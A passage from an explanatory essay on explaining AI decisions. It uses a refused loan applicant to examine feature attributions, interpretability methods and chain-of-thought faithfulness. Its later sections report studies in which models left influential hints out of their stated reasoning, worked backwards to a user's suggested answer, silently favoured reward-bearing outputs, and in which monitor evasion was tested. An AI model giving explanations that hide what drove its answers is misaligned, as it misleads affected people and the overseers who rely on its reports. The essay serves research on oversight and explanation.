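The three methods above use only a model's inputs and outputs. Two models that give the same output for every input therefore get the same attributions, if the methods are run with the same settings. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called "implementation invariance", among the standard axioms. It is appealing because rewriting a program without changing its behaviour shouldn't change the explanation.

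It also limits what attributions can explain. Imagine two AI agents that make identical decisions on every application. One marks down low incomes because it infers that the borrower will struggle to repay, and the other because it is following a rule in the lending policy. Income gets an attribution of −0.15 in both cases. This number measures how much income counted, but a semantic explanation also has to cover what it counted as, such as evidence about repayment or a criterion in a policy. The number also couldn't distinguish between the previous section's two banks, one of which trained its model on repayments and the other on its loan officers' approvals.

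### A score is not a decision

The bank sends the decorator a refusal, not her score of 0.15, and the refusal depends on both the score and a cut-off. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.38, and uses the averages in the table when a fact is missing. With only her income on file, she scores 0.40 and gets the loan. With only her missed payments on file, she scores 0.35 and is refused, and adding her income doesn't change that. So her income accounts for 0.15 of the 0.35 fall in her score but makes no difference to the decision.

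Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a more extreme case. Three features have Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10, and the system acts on any score of 1 or more. The third feature has the largest value but never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when one of the others is present, and either of those is enough to reach 1 by itself.

A partial fix is to calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and a loan as 0. With the cut-off at 0.38, this correctly gives income 0 and missed payments 1. But at cut-offs of both 0.45 and 0.30, each fact gets 0.5, although the decorator would need quite different advice at each. At 0.45, either fact is enough for a refusal, so she would have to put both right. At 0.30, a refusal takes both facts, so putting either right would be enough.

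This happened with one of the Lending Club applicants too. At the original cut-off, either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough to reverse the decision. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues made the cut-off stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both, but SHAP still gave each feature 0.5. A feature can even affect the decision and get a value of zero, if it pushes the decision one way in some orderings and the other way in others. Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer a form of counterfactual explanation that lists each minimal set of facts that would reverse the decision if replaced.

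### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked how often attribution methods contradict one another. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into disagreements. The data scientists minded when the top features, their order or their signs didn't match. One, for example, had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Hardly any minded that the raw numbers differed, since the methods measure different things.

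The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that used seven facts about defendants to predict their risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked those facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed less on a model that classified news articles by topic, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. In a separate survey, the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

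Some of this disagreement is less alarming than it sounds. On the defendants' data, methods that report slopes tended to agree with each other, as did methods that multiply slopes by a distance from a baseline, but the two groups disagreed. The −1 and +10 for the decorator's income differ in the same way. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly traces most of the disagreement to how the methods measure an effect, rather than to some methods being better than others. People who know what each method measures can choose the one that fits their question, though the survey suggests that most people don't choose that way.

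### What the theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods and models, a negative attribution for income does not reliably imply that a slightly higher income would raise the score, though a user might reasonably expect it to.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline, which is Shapley's efficiency rule. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

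A small increase in the decorator's income might make the score rise or fall. Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model for each case, with income getting exactly the same attribution in both. They can do the same for any other pair of responses to small changes in the decorator's income. A test that uses only the attribution cannot tell the two models apart, so its specificity can be no higher than 1 minus its sensitivity, which a coin flip also achieves.

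The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness forces the attribution to equal the score at the decorator's income minus the average score at other incomes. Changing the scores at incomes far from hers could therefore produce any attribution, even if the scores near her income, which she cares about, stayed the same.

The theorem applies to features that vary continuously and to models flexible enough to represent curves with bends, such as neural networks. It does not apply to simple linear models. It is also a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked what happens with ordinary trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting which direction would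 raise the output and at detecting whether the feature mattered locally. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The researchers advise deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model many times to find out.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead.

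The main recent theorem also concerns correlated features, but there the difficulty comes from retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the developers retrain, and complete, meaning that it puts every feature above or below every other, with no ties. If two equally good training runs can produce one model that relies more on salary and another that relies more on bonuses, a faithful ranking has to change between them, so it can't be stable.

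Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in the importance ranking in more than a tenth of the models. In a simulated lender with several correlated kinds of income, the main reason given to 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used. But they found no unstable pairs in real Lending Club data. The order of two features varies by chance between models only if the features are both correlated and similarly important.

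Their remedy is to average the attributions over 25 or more models and report ties. This makes sense for someone studying what predicts default, but less for the decorator, because her refusal came from one particular model and the average mostly describes other models. If that model relied on her salary, "salary" is the faithful answer, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied on her bonus. The training-history explanation is the right place to report this instability.

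### Columns and pixels

An attribution is also only as clear as the feature it is attached to. In *Semantic Match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) defend attributions in medicine, arguing that critics have generalised from a problem with images. If an attribution marks systolic blood pressure as the main reason for a patient's predicted risk, a doctor knows what that feature means and can dispute its importance, perhaps because she knows that a drug is raising the pressure. Browne and Swift pointed out that a single pixel has no such meaning. When a heatmap highlights a dog's head, the viewer supplies the idea "head", but the model may have responded to something else in the same place. *Semantic Match* reproduces an example in which nearly the same heatmap accompanies both a sensible label and an absurd one.

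An explanation has a "semantic match" when what a person sees in it is what it actually captures. In a proposed test for this, the person writes down their reading of a heatmap, such as "it highlights the tail". They then check whether that reading holds for all the other pictures with similar heatmaps, and whether all the pictures for which it holds have similar heatmaps.

Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues turned this into a measurement in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023). They ranked all the examples by how close their attributions were to those of a chosen example, then checked how well the ranking separated the examples that fit the reading from those that didn't. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. On an artificial tabular dataset in which one feature reversed the effect of another, the score was 0.99, so the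 attributions did reflect the reversal.

They also trained a network to classify the red shape in a picture as big or small compared with the shapes around it. It was right 91.5% of the time, but the attributions placed little weight on the red shape. Even the red, largest and smallest shapes together usually got less than half of the weight. The researchers concluded that the network was probably using some accidental pattern.

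That conclusion needs more support. Several of the readings they tested were about the share of attribution on the red shape, and they compared explanations using that same share, so a good match was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that the test also assumes the attributions are faithful, and pixel attributions did badly in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. Resizing the red shape and checking whether the answer changed would have been a more direct test.

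The data may have no column for an idea that matters to the decision. For example, the decorator's bank may have columns for her income and each contract's end date, but none for "unsteady income". If the model combines several columns into something like that idea, the attributions will be spread across them, and a person will have to supply the idea, much as they do with the dog's head.

### What attributions are good for

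*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats attributions as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. That seems about right, and attributions used this way are more useful than the criticisms might suggest.

For debugging, an attribution only has to point to something worth investigating. If a patient's identity number turns out to be the top reason for a diagnosis, it hardly matters whether its exact share is 30% or 40%. A developer can change the number, run the model again and see what happens. Doctors can do a version of this with a tool at the Amsterdam University Medical Center, which predicts complications after intensive care and lists the measurements that raised or lowered each patient's risk. Cinà and colleagues present it as an example of attributions over meaningful columns. (Cinà was affiliated with Pacmed, the company that makes it.)

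Attributions can also reveal that a model uses a forbidden input. Hwang and colleagues note that a high Shapley value for age or race suggests that the feature strongly influenced the result. This evidence is quite strong if the calculation replaces left-out features with values from randomly chosen applicants, because under the dummy rule a feature the model doesn't use should then get zero, apart from sampling error. A value of zero is much weaker evidence that the model does not discriminate, because opposite effects can cancel out and a postcode can stand in for race even when race is not an input.

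Finally, an operator can calculate attributions in the same way every week and look for changes. Suppose the software that reads the bank's forms starts dropping a digit from people's incomes. Income would suddenly become the main reason for hundreds of refusals, which would be a reason to check the forms. The operator would need to keep the baseline fixed and expect attributions to shift somewhat among correlated features whenever the developers retrain the model.

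## What does looking inside the model explain?

Feature attributions can't distinguish between two systems that give the same outputs for different reasons, such as an agent that treats a low income as a warning about repayment and one that only applies a lending rule. Mechanistic interpretability might be able to, because it examines activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and output. A large language model computes thousands of them at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). People can't interpret these numbers directly, so most of the work is finding out what they represent.

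### Reading a game board from activations

The simplest method is probing. A researcher picks a property that the activations might encode, collects examples where that property is already known, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the activations alone.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues probed a network they had trained to play the board game Othello, in an experiment that Chalmers discusses. Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether there is a black tile on square e4. The researcher runs the network through many games and, after each move, records its activations h at some layer and what is on e4. A probe is usually a linear formula, w · h + c, and training adjusts w and c until the result is positive when e4 has a black tile and negative when it doesn't. If the probe also gives the right answers for new games, h must contain information about e4.

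A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. A probe on the bank's model might recover an applicant's postcode from the activations even if the postcode never affects a decision. To test whether the network used its board information, the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one. The network then chose moves that made more sense with a white tile there, which is good evidence that those activations were its record of the board.

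An engineer could test the decorator's loan refusal the same way. The engineer would train a probe to recognise unsteady income, change the model's activations for the decorator's application to the pattern for steady income, and let the run continue. If the model then approved the loan, that would be good evidence that it had refused her because it treated her income as unsteady. If it still refused her, either her income didn't matter or the edit missed another place where the model stored the same information.

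Loans are harder to probe than Othello in one respect. Anyone can see what is on e4, but somebody has to decide which past applicants had "unsteady" incomes, and the probe will learn that person's idea of it. Each proposition also needs its own probe. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly solved this in 2024 by training one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the model had tied to which country. Together, these could read out a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers finds this suggestive but still far from open-ended. He adds that probes suit states that resemble beliefs, and that it isn't obvious how to train one for goals without already knowing the system's goals.

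### What makes an activation about something?

According to Chalmers, most philosophical theories of what a state represents rely on information, use or both. In theories based on information, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. For example, some neurons in the brain represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are in view. In theories based on use, a state represents something if it drives behaviour directed at that thing. If amplifying an activation makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the activation represents cats. A probe alone relies on information, and the Othello intervention added evidence about use.

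Either kind of evidence can mislead by itself. In the bank's old records, a pattern that goes along with unsteady income probably also goes along with self-employment, so we can't tell from the information alone which one it represents. Amplifying the pattern might produce a refusal, but so might amplifying a pattern for high debts or missing documents. The engineer would have a better case if the pattern also appeared for salaried applicants with unsteady incomes, and if amplifying it made the agent start asking about future contracts.

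Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. In the best-known example, from 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where the language model GPT-J holds the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saved its activations as it answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave that answer, and repeated the corrupted run, restoring the saved activations at one place at a time to see which restorations brought "Paris" back. The end of the network mattered most, as expected, since the answer comes straight from there. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered next most. When researchers retrained that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

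The edit looks like a change of belief, but it was fragile. The edited model still didn't answer "The Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called". Chalmers concludes that the method hasn't found a robust representation of the fact. He also distinguishes standing beliefs, which a network would hold in its weights whatever it was doing, from active judgements, which would be in its activations. The edit changed a standing belief, but explaining one refusal also requires identifying the judgements that were active during that run.

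Activation patching, which means copying saved activations from one run into another, suits contrastive questions such as the decorator's: why did the bank refuse her now when it approved her two years ago? An engineer could run both applications, copy activations from the old run into the new one piece by piece, and note which pieces change the refusal back to an approval. This might lead the engineer to the point where the agent reads the contracts' end dates, but she would still need other evidence to say how the agent interpreted them.

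### Where the labels come from

Probing and causal tracing both require a researcher to choose the question in advance. Sparse autoencoders don't. Researchers turned to them because single neurons, the units that make up a network's layers, often seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the activations h at one layer as a sum:

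h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called an internal feature, that the autoencoder learned in training. Each a is the strength of that pattern for the current token, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one thing. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder had 34 million internal features, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature mentioned earlier.

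The features initially have only numbers. To name one, a person or, more often, a language model reads the passages in which the feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. Researchers can then amplify the feature and see how the model's behavior changes. When they amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, but the interpretations came from Claude. The bridge feature also responds to other bridges. Chalmers is particularly doubtful about a feature labelled "sycophancy", which is active when Claude flatters people. A person can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may mark a habit rather than something the model was thinking about or aiming at. An auditor who saw "sycophancy" in a list of active features could easily take it for one of the model's goals.

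A label can also miss how a unit affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label describes the kind of text that activates it but doesn't mention John, so in Chalmers's terms the label covers the information but not the use.

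The "≈" in the formula can also stand for a large error. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that when people replaced one layer's activations with the best autoencoders' versions of them, the model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. So the features left out something the model needed. Researchers have also tried autoencoders on networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything, and found that the usual summary scores often aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has captured what a trained network learned.

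### Following a decision through the network

A circuit is a group of internal parts that work together to do a particular job. An attribution graph maps the parts that contributed to one answer to one prompt. To build it, researchers use the network's sensitivities to estimate how much each active feature affected later features and the answer, then keep the strongest links.

Anthropic's researchers used a graph of Claude Opus 4.6's features to study why it had ignored a tool's result. They had asked the model to do a sum whose answer is 491, using a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model replied 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature labelled "ends with 91" was already active while the model was reading the question, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, the earlier one more strongly. Fraser-Taliente,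 Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, conclude that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool.

This is close to a semantic explanation of one run. It covers what the model took the answer to be and why it didn't use the tool's answer, but not what the model was aiming at. Two features about final digits don't show whether it was hiding the discrepancy or just trusting its own arithmetic. The link strengths are also estimates, with some of the same weaknesses as the attributions in the previous section, so the best check is to change a feature and rerun the model.

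### A log of goals and judgements

Chalmers's idea of thought logging offers a standard for judging these methods. He imagines a separate program that takes in everything about a system's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and writes out the system's current goals and judgements. His sample log for a chess program records, in order, the goal of winning the game, a judgement with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

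A full log would be endless, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only active or important attitudes. He also proposes "reason logging", which would link each entry to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. With reasons included, a log for the decorator might look like this:

1. Goal: avoid loans that people are unlikely to repay.
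2. Judgement: her two biggest contracts end in April.
3. Supposition: she finds no new work.
4. Judgement (credence 0.7): her income will fall. Reason: 2.
5. Action: refuse the loan. Reasons: 1 and 4.

This log includes entry 3 but doesn't link it to the refusal, so no reader would tell the decorator that the system treated her as having no upcoming work. A log like this would contain nearly everything a semantic explanation needs, except the listener's contrastive question.

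None of the methods so far comes close to thought logging. Causal tracing and probing can only be applied to propositions that somebody has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders can find things that nobody specified in advance, which Chalmers counts as a major strength, but they mostly list concepts and don't show whether the system believed something or only supposed it. The text that a model writes while working on a problem already consists of sentences about goals and judgements, but it is often a false or incomplete record of the process, as the next section discusses. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades to achieve.

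### Neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) take what they call a first step towards Chalmers's goal. They treat each neuron as a piece of evidence and calculate how strongly it counts for or against any proposition.

They start with a sample of situations, for instance pictures of handwritten digits together with the correct answers. A neuron's "reasons vector" is the list of its activations, one for each situation. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. Begin with a probability for each situation, then multiply each probability by e to the power of the neuron's activation there, and rescale so that they add up to 1. Situations in which the neuron is more active become more likely. The strength with which the neuron favours a proposition A is

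strength = ½ log (odds of A afterwards ÷ odds of A before)

Suppose the sample is four past borrowers, two who defaulted and two who repaid, all equally likely at first. A neuron's activation is 2 for both defaulters and 0 for the others. The odds of default start at 1 and rise to e², or about 7.4, so the neuron favours "this borrower will default" with a strength of 1. To interpret a group of neurons, you add their vectors and do the same calculation.

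Hornischer and Leitgeb tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. Neurons in early layers favoured or opposed the propositions only weakly, while those in later layers did so much more strongly. Hornischer and Leitgeb then intervened in one hidden layer. For pictures of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. This changed the network's answer every time for every digit except 1. A large disturbance could break a correct answer in many ways, so they also tried a harder test. They changed the 20 neurons that most favoured a particular digit, to make the network identify that digit when it wasn't in the picture. This worked about 60% of the time, but less well for 3, 4 and 9.

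Unlike sparse autoencoders, the method needs no second network and gives numbers for whole propositions. But the strengths come from information, and the choice of sample limits what they can distinguish. If the borrowers with unsteady incomes in the bank's sample are exactly those who defaulted, every neuron favours "has an unsteady income" and "will default" equally. "Reason" here also means evidence for a belief, so the method doesn't cover the system's goals or its reasons for acting.

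### Turning activations into sentences

The newest methods use language models to describe activations in words. The natural language autoencoders from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic work like sparse autoencoders, except that they encode the activations as a paragraph of English. One copy of the model receives the activations for a single token and writes a description. Another copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close.

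The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

Guessing the mean every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The researchers first trained the two copies on summaries of ordinary text, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6–0.8. Nothing in the training rewards true or even readable sentences, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true, and the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

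The descriptions contain many false details. When the model read a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. All these checks compared the descriptions with what the model had been reading. Descriptions of what the model believed can't be checked against a text, and their error rate could be different.

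Interventions can help test whether a description of a model's activations explains its behavior. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had standing instructions that included a formula rewarding even numbers. When a user asked for an odd number, Claude almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers took descriptions of its activations at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. Since the edit only changed whether even numbers were rewarded or penalized, this is good evidence that the original description had captured something that Claude represented as true and that affected its answers. A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse",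 worked only about half the time.

An activation oracle is a related tool that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" It is convenient when the researcher knows what to ask. But in tests of oracles built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The team trained their oracles on a single narrow dataset, so better ones are probably possible. They still prefer unprompted descriptions for open-ended work, because an oracle can use the question to guess an answer. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the unprompted descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply, and a researcher would probably not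 have thought to ask about it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic paper from 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, which produces a ranked list of words instead of sentences. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in its activations affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones, then averaged the results over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, J. Multiplying that layer's activations by J, and then by the table the model uses to turn final activations into words, shows which words the activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

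Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list before Claude answered. When they swapped the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had thought of rugby. Over many trials, such swaps put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The lens can also show steps that never appear in the output. While Claude was copying out an unrelated sentence and silently working out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared on the list and then "seven". According to Anthropic's summary, once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. That flexibility is part of what we would expect if the model were thinking about France, and it is evidence about how the model uses the pattern.

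The lens misses a lot, however. The patterns it detects make up at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. In one test, Claude correctly predicted an adjective as the next word of a passage, but the word "adjective" appeared on the list only when the researchers asked about the part of speech. So a model can act on something the lens doesn't show, and that might include a learned habit of marking down certain applicants. The basic lens also handles only single-token words, and a list of words has the same ambiguity as a list of concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from a version that filters out noisy readings and more reliably finds intermediate steps like "nine".

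### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated concepts. During 2026, several groups argued that this mixing was much less severe than people had thought. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and they used neurons to trace circuits directly.

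In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, written for the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He cautions that the 90% depends on how much weak activity you ignore and on what counts as one job. He attributes much of the remaining untidiness to neurons' jobs growing during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", where the two letters are never next to each other. Cammarata had earlier helped persuade the field that neurons were muddled, and in 2023 an automated project he started at OpenAI could interpret at most about 1.7% of the neurons it examined.

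His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea more definitely in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test isn't very demanding, since "something about Colorado" would be enough to pick out a text about Denver. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

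Shone and Dunlap, in work for an Anthropic fellowship, studied what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. The "John" neuron seems muddled judging by the texts that activate it, but it contributes the same word each time.

### How much of the network do we need to understand?

Even if all of this is right, it may not explain many decisions. Tigges and colleagues found that their model worked almost normally with only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 active-layer neurons they considered for each token. But that is 320 in every layer for every token, and an agent may read thousands of tokens before it refuses a loan. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest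 of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even with a perfect label on each neuron, a list of them all would be too long for anyone to follow, and a large network may have no description that is both short and accurate.

Ordinary explanations also leave things out, as Miller's example of a car crash with 30 causes shows, so being selective isn't necessarily a fault. But it's hard to know that you haven't left out something important. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to catch behaviour that nobody expected. Labels that people have checked on ordinary text may be least reliable in the unusual cases where an explanation matters most.

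The usual reply is that partial knowledge can be useful. When Bushnaq criticised sparse autoencoders for losing so much of a model's performance, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agreed that this seemed true but guessed that the autoencoders could be useful tools anyway. There is now better evidence that partial knowledge is useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything new or fully explaining the network. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples, and were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Using the neurons, the researchers also found evidence suggesting that most of the methods they tested for making models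 "unlearn" dangerous knowledge only hide it.

How much an engineer needs to understand depends on the claim she wants to make. To show that the decorator was refused because of the contracts' end dates, she might need only one well-tested pattern and an intervention that reverses the decision. But to assure an auditor that nothing in the network acted as a proxy for race, she would have to account for all the other patterns too, including any her tools miss.

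## Does a system's stated reasoning show why it acted?

The easiest way to find out why an AI agent refused a loan is to read what it wrote. Many language models now write a chain of thought, which is text in which they work through a problem before answering it. The agent at the decorator's bank might have written, "Must avoid loans that won't be repaid. Two biggest contracts end in April, last time they had a year to run. Income likely to fall. Decline." This text, along with any reasons the agent gives afterwards, is its stated reasoning. It passes the first three tests for a semantic explanation, but nobody can tell by reading it whether it passes the fourth, faithfulness.

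### Planting a hint

The usual way to test faithfulness is to add something to the model's input that shouldn't affect the answer, then check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. Suppose the bank takes 200 applications that its agent approved and adds a note to each saying that the branch manager would refuse it. The agent now refuses 40 of them. Nothing else changed, so the note probably caused most of these refusals, though a few might have happened anyway because language models don't always give the same answer twice. If the agent mentions the note in 10 of the 40, its reasoning is faithful about the note 25% of the time.

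Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed the pattern, and only one mentioned the pattern. In the rest, the models justified the answer as if they had chosen it on its merits. In another test, the models gave answers that matched social stereotypes but justified those answers with other details from the question.

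Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the researchers asked them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether two such models' chains of thought mentioned hints that had changed their answers. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the file's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and those of DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% and 19% respectively. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity wasn't the reason for the omissions.

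Other tests have produced different rates. Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 described the influence of a cue, such as a professor's opinion, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. The training seems to help, but the rate depends so much on the cue and on what counts as mentioning it that no single figure describes how faithful a model is.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints, using pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and supported each answer with an argument, sometimes changing the facts to do so. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of the pairs, and the best reasoning models did it in well under 1%. The older problem of reasoning that omits an influence on the model's choice still occurred in 2026, when the Claude model described in the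 previous section favoured even numbers without mentioning the reward for them.

An explanation that fails a hint test can still be partly true. The decorator's contracts may really have counted against her, and the manager's note may have been enough to change the outcome. But she asked what made the difference, and an explanation that leaves out the note gives her the wrong answer.

### How a model said it added 36 and 59

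Hint tests show that an explanation leaves something out, but researchers have to look inside the model to find out what happened instead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using the circuit methods from the previous section.

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, which it answered correctly without writing out any steps. Inside the model, one path estimated the answer at about 92. Another path worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

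Schoolbooks explain addition this way. The model probably gave this answer because it learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but learned to do them in whatever way worked during training. Nothing suggests that it was lying. It gave the standard explanation, much as a bank's agent might when explaining a refusal.

The same researchers gave the model a harder problem that involved the cosine of a large number, and told it that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out steps that ended in 4. Its internal features indicated that it had worked backwards from 4, choosing a value for the middle step that would lead to it. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. Someone who read only the text would have had no reason to trust one set of written steps more than the other.

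### When a model needs to write things down

If a model adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, the explanation it writes afterwards need not match how it got the answer. If the sum has twelve digits, the model may need to write down each carry and read it back, and the text is then part of the process that produces the answer.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that hint tests mostly study cases where the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. It can follow a hint like "the professor thinks it's D" without working anything out, so it has no need to mention the hint. When the researchers made the hints complicated enough to require several steps of working, the models wrote those steps out. Models could learn to disguise the steps, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed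 strategies written by people. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found something similar that year. When a clue was hard enough to need written working, the models almost always revealed that they were using it.

This helps anyone checking an agent that spends hours on a task, because the agent can't plan all of that without writing. It helps less with a single refusal. An agent may need to write in order to find the decorator's contracts among six months of documents, but turning her down could take a single step, even if the reason is an unspoken bias against people in her trade. Models can also do some intermediate steps without writing them down, as one did with 3² − 2 in the previous section, and what they can do without writing may change as they improve.

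Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer by altering that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then let the model continue. The answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others. This suggests that, on the latter tasks, the answer did not depend on the written reasoning.

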